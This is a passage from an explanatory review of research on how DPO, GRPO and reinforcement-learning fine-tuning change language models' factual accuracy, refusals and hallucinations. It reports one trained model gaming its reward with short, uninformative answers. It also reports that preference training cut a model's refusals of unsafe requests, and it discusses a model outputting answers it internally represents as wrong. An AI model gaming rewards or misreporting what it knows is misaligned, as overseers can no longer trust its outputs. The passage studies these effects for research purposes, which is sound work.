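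One explanation is that longer responses soon diverge. For example, the preferred response might be "Mia was born in April" and the rejected response "Her birthday is in June". The model predicts the first word of each from the same prompt, so the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the rejected one largely cancel there. After that, the preceding text differs, so no upward push balances the downward pushes on the rejected response.

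Ren tested this in a small model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. He trained it on random sequences of equal length. When he used only updates that raised the probability of sequences, the model's predictions became flatter, because each update raised a different token. When he added equally strong updates that lowered the probability of other sequences, the predictions became more concentrated. Updates that lower different tokens all tend to move probability to the token that is already most likely, so their effects accumulate.

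This suggests that, for facts, squeezing should be weaker in a pair of one-word answers such as "April" and "June" than in a pair of biographies. However, the argument relies on the features staying fixed, and a different problem with one-word answers appeared in experiments that also trained the features.

### What happened to the probabilities during DPO

Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on the same models and datasets they had used to study SFT. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses kept growing, so the models learned to tell them apart. But after prolonged training, the log-probabilities of both responses fell. Rephrased versions of the preferred response also became less likely, though more slowly than rephrased versions of the rejected one.

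In one run, the researchers trained a model with SFT for ten passes through the data and then switched to DPO at the same learning rate. Most of the responses they tracked then lost probability much faster than they had during SFT. This included strings of shuffled words that had little in common with either the preferred or the rejected response. Ren attributes this to the accumulated squeezing from thousands of rejected responses. Each has a weak effect on any given prompt, but together they can outweigh the direct push in favour of the preferred response.

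To find where the probability had gone, the researchers recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO. For comparison, the log-probability of the preferred response rose from −130 to −90 during SFT. The most likely tokens also gained probability when Ren replaced the preceding text with random words, so the models had become more confident even when the context made no sense.

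This is good evidence of overconfidence, but the most likely tokens don't form a response that the model would write. Each is the model's best guess given the earlier words of the preferred response, and together they may not be grammatical. The measurement shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but not whether they became less accurate.

Some of the responses the models generated became repetitive. One contained repeated thanks to the user "for using me", and another contained a long series of questions beginning "What if it makes you". Squeezing may explain this, since a model that assigns nearly all its probability to the most likely next token can easily get stuck in a loop. Ren gives examples of such responses but doesn't report how often they occurred.

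*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes squeezing in models that process images as well as text, and links it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already tell apart from the preferred ones. The DPO loss on such pairs is small, but the push against the rejected response can remain disproportionately large. The paper attributes squeezing to the lack of control over this push, not to preference training itself.

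### Running SFT on both responses first

If squeezing is worst when the rejected response is already unlikely, making rejected responses more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by comparing a model trained on both the preferred and the rejected responses during SFT with one trained only on the preferred responses. Both models had two passes of SFT and identical DPO training. ChatGPT and Claude 3 then judged which model's responses were more helpful. The table shows how often the model trained on both responses won.

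| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the model trained on both responses did slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected responses, but it then outperformed the other model. The probability measurements support the explanation, because other responses lost probability more slowly during DPO and the most likely tokens became less dominant when DPO began. Both models still produced some repetitive responses.

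The judges disagreed considerably about the size of the benefit, and they assessed helpfulness rather than truth. The method is riskier for facts than for style because, if the rejected response contains a false date, SFT on both responses teaches the model that date and relies on DPO to correct it. Ren raises a similar concern about sensitive or inappropriate content. He suggests training on a variety of valid responses instead, which would spread the model's probability more evenly before DPO begins.

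Another option is on-policy training, which uses the model's own responses. The model usually assigns high probability to these, so lowering the probability of the rejected ones resembles the case in the last column of the Holdner table, where every other answer gained probability. However, someone or something must judge new responses during training, which DPO was meant to avoid.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

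Other researchers had also noticed that preferred responses can lose probability during DPO. *DPO-Shift* reports that both preferred and rejected responses lost probability, on test data as well as training data. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. They consider it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as those with the opposite meaning.

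They reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Opposing tokens that gained |
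|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | None reported |

Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" moved probability from "Yes" mainly to other spellings of "yes", so the loss was harmless. But training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" much more likely.

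Ren's simplified model can't explain this, because with fixed features the paired pushes would have raised the preferred token. Razin and colleagues let the features change too. Suppose each answer has a one-dimensional vector, −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes", and its logit is that number multiplied by the model's representation of the prompt. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the representation in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is +1. A move of 1 changes the logits by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but the only logit that rises is that of the opposite answer, "Yes".

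For longer responses, they propose a similarity score based on the model's internal representations. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of these representations over all token positions in the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the responses are more similar and that training is more likely to lower the probability of the preferred one. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented this drop more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

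These results show that preference training can replace an answer with its opposite, which would be false if the question were factual. But the prompts asked for agreement with statements, and the safety test measured refusals, so neither experiment measured hallucinations. Ren's explanation suggests that developers should avoid rejected responses to which the model assigns low probability, while Razin and colleagues' explanation suggests avoiding pairs of responses that the model represents in nearly the same way.

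### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a related problem in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method often used to improve reasoning. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses and a checker marks each one right or wrong. GRPO weights each response by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are right, each right one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then pushes the probability of the right responses up and that of the wrong ones down.

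During this training, the likelihood of correct responses sometimes barely rose or fell. To test whether penalising wrong responses caused this, the researchers generated eight responses to each of 40 mathematics questions and updated the model once with an increased learning rate. For most questions, correct responses gained considerably more probability when the researchers left the wrong responses out of the update.

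The wrong responses often contain correct steps. In one example, the question is how many odd prime numbers are less than 30. The wrong response lists all the primes correctly but counts eight odd ones instead of nine. GRPO gives every token in that response the same negative weight, so it penalises the correct list along with the miscount. As a result, a correct response that contains the same list loses probability.

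Deng and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty for selected tokens. They estimate how much penalising each token in a wrong response would lower the probability of the correct responses, based on how similar the model's prediction errors and internal representations are at that token and at tokens in the correct responses. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, they shrink or remove that token's penalty. Across five training set-ups with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, this raised the average score on five mathematics tests by 0.8 to 2.4 points compared with GRPO. Leaving out wrong responses altogether lowered the average by 1.3 points in the one set-up where they tried it, so penalising wrong responses is also useful.

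The gains varied between tests. The 3-billion-parameter model had the largest average gain, but its score fell on two of the five tests. Almost all of the gain came from one small test, where its score rose from 35% to 47.5%. These tests also measure reasoning, so they don't show whether the correction reduces false statements about people or places.

Overconfidence can also develop without downward pushes. Tomihari (2026) points out in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* that a model's internal representations of different texts are often similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When representations overlap, part of each update that rewards a token raises that token more than any other, whatever the context. The model tends to sample tokens it already favours, so rewarding them makes its predictions more concentrated.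 A rise in confidence after reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself show that squeezing is the cause.

### Factual accuracy after preference training

None of these experiments measured squeezing and false statements in the same model. To connect the two, researchers would have to vary how likely the rejected responses are while keeping the preferred responses and the length of the model's answers the same. They would then count false answers and refusals. If squeezing affects accuracy, sampled answers should become less accurate on questions where the model's most likely answer was wrong and more accurate where it was right.

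In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed measurements of factual accuracy under DPO. They first trained Llama-2 7B to write biographies of 500 people and kept 183 others for testing. For one set of preference pairs, they sampled several biographies from the pre-trained model and used FActScore to choose a more accurate one as preferred and a less accurate one as rejected. For another set, the preferred biographies came from a copy of the model that could look up documents, and the rejected ones from the model without this help.

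| Training | True claims | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, both responses its own | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, preferred response written with documents | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The biographies written with documents were much more accurate, with 55.4% true claims, yet training the model to prefer them produced the least accurate model. Lin and colleagues suggest that these biographies contained facts the model didn't know, which taught it to make unfamiliar claims. This agrees with the work on unfamiliar training examples. Squeezing is a less likely explanation, because the model generated the rejected biographies itself, so their probability probably wasn't low to begin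 with. Training on these pairs also penalised the true claims in the model's own biographies, which may have reduced its accuracy further.

DPO reduced false claims when both responses came from the model itself. True and false biographies of the same person can be very similar, so Razin and colleagues' account might predict that the preferred response would become less probable. Lin and colleagues did not report these probabilities, but any such fall did no visible harm to accuracy.

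They then tested Llama-2 70B on general instructions. Some preference pairs rewarded helpfulness and others rewarded factual accuracy. In the table, the figures for claims are for biographies. The win rate compares each model's responses to general instructions with those of the model trained on helpfulness pairs.

| Training | True claims | Correct claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
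| Ordinary SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Ordinary SFT, then DPO for helpfulness | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary SFT, then DPO for factual accuracy | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Ordinary SFT, then DPO for both | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |
| SFT with its own responses to factual prompts | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1% |
| The same, then DPO for both | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

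DPO for helpfulness increased the number of false claims per biography by 31%, but it also made the biographies 22% longer. For a given length, false claims rose by only about 7%, so most of the increase came from the added length. On two other sets of factual prompts, the share of true claims rose from 38.6% to 41.6% in one and fell from 54.4% to 52.9% in the other, while the number of false claims rose in both. Lin and colleagues attribute the extra errors to a reward that favours long, detailed responses, and squeezing isn't needed to explain their results.

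Pairs based on factual accuracy can therefore reduce hallucinations, but training on them alone gives a smaller gain in helpfulness. An earlier study, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), built such pairs automatically by sampling several responses to each prompt and scoring their truthfulness. Its training data included ten biographies of each of 296 people, which gives up to 45 pairs per person. *Mask-DPO* (2025) uses finer factual labels than one score per response, which could allow training to penalise a false date without also lowering the probability of the true sentences around it.

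Combining both kinds of pairs recovered the helpfulness but not all of the accuracy. The model in the bottom row gave more correct claims than any other in the table, and far fewer false ones than the model trained with ordinary SFT and DPO for helpfulness. But its DPO stage raised the number of false claims from 19.5 to 28.5 per biography, even though some of the pairs rewarded accuracy.

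## Scoring that rewards guessing, in tests and in reinforcement learning

Lin and colleagues attributed the extra false claims of their DPO-trained models to a reward that favoured long, detailed responses. Kalai and colleagues give scoring a much larger role. They argue that pre-training makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that later training leaves them in place because most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Their argument doesn't depend on how learning one fact changes a model's other answers. Researchers can test the claim about scoring in reinforcement learning by changing the reward for declining to answer and counting the false answers that result.

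### Telling true statements from false ones

Kalai and colleagues start by comparing the production of true statements with their recognition. In their Is-It-Valid test, half of the items are true statements from the same source as the training text, and the other half are plausible false statements picked at random. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this test by accepting a statement only when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible false statements.

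The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply errors in the model's own output:

- It accepts false statements. The model gives each of these a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the share of false statements it accepts can't exceed the total probability the model gives them.
- It rejects true statements. If the model is well calibrated, statements below the threshold are about as common in its own output as in real text. Only a little of that output can be true, because each true statement below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest must be false.

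Adding these together gives the lower bound

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model and real text produce statements above the threshold.

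If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model might spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364 set by the 364 false dates. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the classifier's error rate is 50%, and the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. A model that names a date at random is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

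Other errors occur because the model is unsuited to the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun came too early in the sentence, so it errs at least half the time however much text it is trained on. In ten separate trials, they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

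### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues connect the error rate to the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With $N$ training examples, they prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} + \delta \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - s_N$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays, and $s_N = (35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ is an allowance for chance that shrinks as the amount of data grows. They summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact figure depends on the amount of data. With $\delta = 0$ and 20% singletons, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

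Singletons, the people mentioned only once, indicate how much the training text leaves out. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements concern singletons, an estimate devised by Alan Turing predicts that about 20% of further statements would concern people who haven't appeared at all, whose birthdays the model can't know. The errors don't have to fall on the singletons themselves, because the model may have memorised their birthdays.

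The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is chosen at random, independently of the other answers. Errors in the text would probably lead to more hallucinations, while patterns that link facts would lead to fewer. The proof doesn't assume a transformer or next-word prediction, but the bound is only informative if $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the rate at which the pre-training loss changes when the probabilities of all statements above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If $\delta$ were large, this simple rescaling would reduce the loss, so training should lead to it.

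### Why a model can escape the bound by declining

The bound counts "I don't know" as a valid response. Suppose people answer a birthday question correctly half the time and say "I don't know" the other half, but the training text contains no example with the date. A calibrated model also says "I don't know" half the time and otherwise picks a date at random, so about 49.9% of its responses are false. The bound gives 49.5%.

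A model that always declines makes no errors. It declines twice as often as people do, so $\delta$ rises to 0.5 and the bound drops below zero. Pre-training penalises such a model heavily, because it gives no probability to the dates in real text. But fine-tuning can use a different objective, so it could produce a model that declines whenever it lacks the answer without violating the bound. OpenAI's measurements, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Poor calibration alone doesn't make a model truthful, since it can result from overconfidence as well as from frequent refusals.

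Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They argue that a system with a calculator and a fixed database of questions could say "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents their account alongside a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every possible input. Both claims can be true if a refusal counts as a failure to match the ground truth.

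### Right-or-wrong scoring

Fine-tuning could therefore remove many of these errors, and Kalai and colleagues attribute their persistence to how developers measure progress. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which a refusal may still score below a partly false response.

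*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents a revised version of the argument. One of its examples compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

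One simple safeguard, tested on four models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, has the model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers agree. If they don't, the system declines to answer. In the tests, this reduced both false and correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The comparison shows that ranking systems by accuracy can place a less truthful one higher, but it is weaker evidence that such rankings cause hallucinations in deployed models. Kalai and colleagues say, plausibly, that developers use scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, but developers can also measure false answers separately and consider them in those choices. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk.

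### Charging for wrong answers

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold $t$ to the instructions of existing tests. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If $q$ is the probability that the model's answer is correct, its expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's probability of being right, $q$, is greater than the threshold $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ and should decline. Under right-or-wrong scoring, which corresponds to $t = 0$, its expected score is 0.6 and it should guess.

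| Chance of being right | $t=0$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.75$ | $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Artificial Analysis's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, follows the same rule at $t = 0.5$. The 2026 version of the proposal gives $t$ points for declining and none for a wrong answer, which changes the scale but not the best decision.

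Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used, but stating the penalty in every question is new. If the prompt doesn't mention the penalty, a cautious model does well on tests with high penalties and one that guesses more does well on tests with low penalties, so neither is best overall. If the prompt states it, a single model can adapt to each test. According to Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini in accuracy when the instructions state the scoring.

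The scheme treats all errors as equally serious and allows only three outcomes. A response such as "sometime in autumn" is more useful than a refusal and less likely to be wrong than an exact date, but it doesn't clearly fit any of the three. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and note that longer texts would need degrees of error, since a biography can contain one falsehood or many.

### Reinforcement learning that removed refusals

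Reinforcement learning is a better test of the theory than a leaderboard because the score directly shapes the model. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They instructed the models in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but a correct answer scored 1 and anything else 0.

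The researchers then gave the models questions with no answer. Some were mathematics problems that lacked essential information, and others were factual questions such as where all aliens are located. All four models declined to answer less often after training. On the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a set labelled by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. After training, the refusal rate was 2% or lower in nine of the twelve combinations of model and question set.

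To reverse this, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the point. The table compares the models after each kind of training. The last column is an unweighted average over five mathematics tests.

| Model | Unanswerable problems in training | Unanswerable mathematics declined (UMWP) | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Mathematics accuracy |
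|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 1% | 1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 81% | 94% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 8% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10% | 85% | 99% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | 0% | 16% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10% | 4% | 35% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 0% | 1% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% | 79% | 70% | 31.8% |

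Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on average, and by up to 10 on one small competition test. It fell further when a larger share of the problems was unanswerable. With half the training set unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped from about 55% to 45%. Faulty data may explain some of the loss. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the problems to make them unanswerable, and it succeeded only 87% of the time in a sample the researchers checked.

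The high refusal rates on factual questions are hard to interpret because none of those questions has an answer. A model that declined every factual question would score 100%, and Shi and colleagues didn't test how often their models declined answerable ones. A model can also see from the prompt that a mathematics problem is missing a number, but not that it doesn't know someone's birthday. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for declining unanswerable questions and gives extra credit if it then correctly explains what is missing or unclear.

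### Separating a refusal from an error

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the scoring claim on questions that do have answers. They trained models with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question. One version scored a correct answer +1 and everything else −1. The other scored a correct answer +1, a refusal 0 and a false answer −1, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule at $t = 0.5$. They trained the models on one question set, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three others. The table gives averages over all four sets without retrieved documents. Refusals are calculated as the remainder after correct and false answers.

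| Model | Training | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
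| Qwen2.5-7B | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two-level reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-level reward had the effect Kalai and colleagues predict. Refusals almost disappeared, and both correct and false answers became more common. This happens because GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group. If a group contains only refusals and false answers, the two-level reward gives them all −1, so the model learns nothing. If the group also contains a correct answer, training makes refusals less likely. The three-level reward scores refusals above false answers, so training makes refusals more likely whenever the other responses in the group are false.

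The three-level reward cut Llama's false answers by more than half, but it also reduced correct answers by about 1 per 100 questions for Llama and about 4 per 100 for Qwen. When the prompt included retrieved documents, Llama's correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4% and its false answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for refusing to answer. With a refusal reward of $r$, a model should answer when its probability of being correct exceeds $(1+r)/2$, because answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing. These results are for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents.

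| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model declined more as the threshold rose, as the theory predicts. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of zero because it gives the largest difference between correct and false answers, but that measure uses the same weights as the reward, so the result is only weak evidence of which setting users would prefer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports a similar trade-off. Moderate rewards for declining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

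Wei and colleagues also tested other abilities with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose slightly with the three-level reward, from 83.0% to 84.6%, while the model trained with R-Tuning declined 91% of the problems. The three-level reward therefore didn't teach the model to decline everything unfamiliar in style, though one mathematics test can't rule out losses in writing or programming.

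### Checking whole responses against documents

The reward for a long response has to account for many claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on ordinary user requests. They gave a response 1 point if a checking model found no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise, so one contradicted claim reduced the score to 0.

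With this reward, "I don't know" scores as high as a correct answer. In the 2026 form of Kalai and colleagues' rule, this corresponds to a threshold of 100%, at which declining is never worse than answering. A KL penalty for departing from the original model keeps the trained model from declining everything. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty too weak in one comparison, the model got its reward by giving very short, uninformative responses.

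The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. PopQA and GPQA contain short factual and scientific questions, and the biographies column gives the share of claims that were false. The last column averages ten tests of instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning and programming.

| Training | False answers, PopQA | False answers, GPQA | False claims, biographies | Ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
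| None | 71.2% | 50.0% | 76.2% | 61.6 |
| SFT on its most accurate responses | 70.4% | 50.0% | 75.3% | 61.2 |
| DPO for accuracy | 65.2% | 49.1% | 66.9% | 61.2 |
| Reward for general quality | 68.8% | 48.0% | 80.4% | 60.6 |
| Reward for share of supported claims | 43.6% | 41.1% | 51.7% | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 26.8% | 28.3% | 45.8% | 62.2 |

After training with the all-or-nothing reward, the model declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. It also answered fewer questions correctly, by about 2 in 100 on PopQA and 5 in 100 on GPQA. The average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Rewarding the share of supported claims worked less well and reduced the model's AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2, because the model learned to write true statements that were vague or irrelevant.

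The ability scores are less reassuring than they look, because Chen and colleagues stopped training if any of them dropped by more than 10%. The results therefore couldn't show a large loss. The knowledge scores are more informative. When the prompt required an answer to every question, the model got 20.6% of PopQA right after training, compared with 20.2% before, so it had become less willing to answer but had not lost the facts.

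### One model for every threshold

Each of these rewards sets a single level of acceptable risk. Kalai and colleagues' proposal requires one model that adjusts to the threshold in the prompt, and two studies cast doubt on whether training can produce such a model. Wu and colleagues trained a model on randomly chosen thresholds and found that its hallucination rate barely changed with the threshold, which they attributed to noise in training. Mohamadi and colleagues argued that a model's limited capacity may force it to specialise in one level of risk.

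*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) replies that the training method was at fault. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers, which cancels out the size of the penalty if the group contains only two different rewards. With two right and six wrong answers, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. Most groups in the paper's experiments contained only one or two different rewards, so the threshold had little effect on what the model learned.

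Without the division, the weights in this example are 1.5 and −0.5 when the penalty for an error is 1 point, and 7.5 and −2.5 when it is 9. The weights now depend on the threshold, but questions with high thresholds can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply every reward by $(1-t)^b$ and gradually raise $b$ from 0 to 1. This doesn't change whether answering is worthwhile, because all rewards for a question are multiplied by the same positive number.

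He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and factual questions. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they reproduced Wu and colleagues' method, the threshold had almost no effect. They also report that their own method largely preserves general abilities compared with standard reinforcement learning, both in this model and in one with 30 billion parameters.

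This is good evidence against the claim that one model can't adjust. But at the strictest setting, the model's accuracy was 81% rather than the 90% requested, so it still answered too often. The best decision under the rule depends on the true chance of being right, and a reward can't guarantee that the model estimates that chance correctly.

### Guessing without forgetting

The scoring account explains several results that interference doesn't. Wei and colleagues' two-level reward increased both correct and false answers. If training had overwritten facts, correct answers would have become rarer. After Shi and colleagues trained models only on mathematics, the models declined fewer unanswerable factual questions. In both cases, training made models more likely to answer, and changing the reward or adding questions that call for a refusal reversed the effect.

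Scoring that rewards guessing doesn't explain why a model loses facts it knew. A refusal is never correct, so a model that only replaces refusals with guesses can't give fewer correct answers than before. But in Wei and colleagues' experiment, SFT eliminated Llama's refusals and lowered its accuracy from 32.1% to 24.8%. Forgetting is one possible cause. Another is that the model stopped reasoning before it answered, since SFT also reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 83% to 16%.

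Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with invented places are clearer. Learning name-like strings made the model forget far more known facts than learning identifiers did. The loss and the kind of answer were the same in both cases, so scoring can't explain the difference.

A threshold could still limit the harm from forgetting. Suppose learning about Bergadena lowers the probability a model gives to Milan being in Italy from 95% to 60%. If that probability matches its chance of being right, the model should decline to answer under a 75% threshold. This avoids a possible false answer but also withholds a fact the model can still often produce. If the new training instead raises the probability of Greece to 80%, that answer will pass the threshold and the model will give the wrong country.

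## Whether the fact is lost or only no longer said

Suppose a model says Milan is in Italy before fine-tuning and in Greece afterwards. The usual measure counts this as forgetting, but the wrong answer doesn't show what changed inside the model. Training may have erased the link between Milan and Italy, or the link may remain but no longer be retrieved by this question. The model's internal activity may also still identify Italy as the right answer even though it answers Greece.

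A developer can restore an erased fact only by training the model on it again or supplying a document that contains it. A surviving fact may return with a different prompt, some reasoning before the answer, or brief retraining. The difference also matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Better data would help a model that has lost the fact. But if the model still represents Italy as correct and outputs Greece, the problem is closer to misreporting, and more knowledge wouldn't fix it.

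Failure to recall a fact is not evidence of an intent to deceive. People often can't recall a name they know, and they aren't lying when this happens. A claim of deception would need further evidence, for example that the model answers truthfully except when a false answer earns a reward. None of the recall and forgetting experiments below tests for this.

### Old facts that return after fine-tuning

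Zheng and colleagues, who compared the same model before and after fine-tuning, introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge intact. Their evidence is the recovery test described earlier, in which retraining on half of the old invented people brought back the answers about the other half. The retraining couldn't have taught the model those answers, because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. Recovery was almost complete when the researchers ran the test right after the initial collapse.

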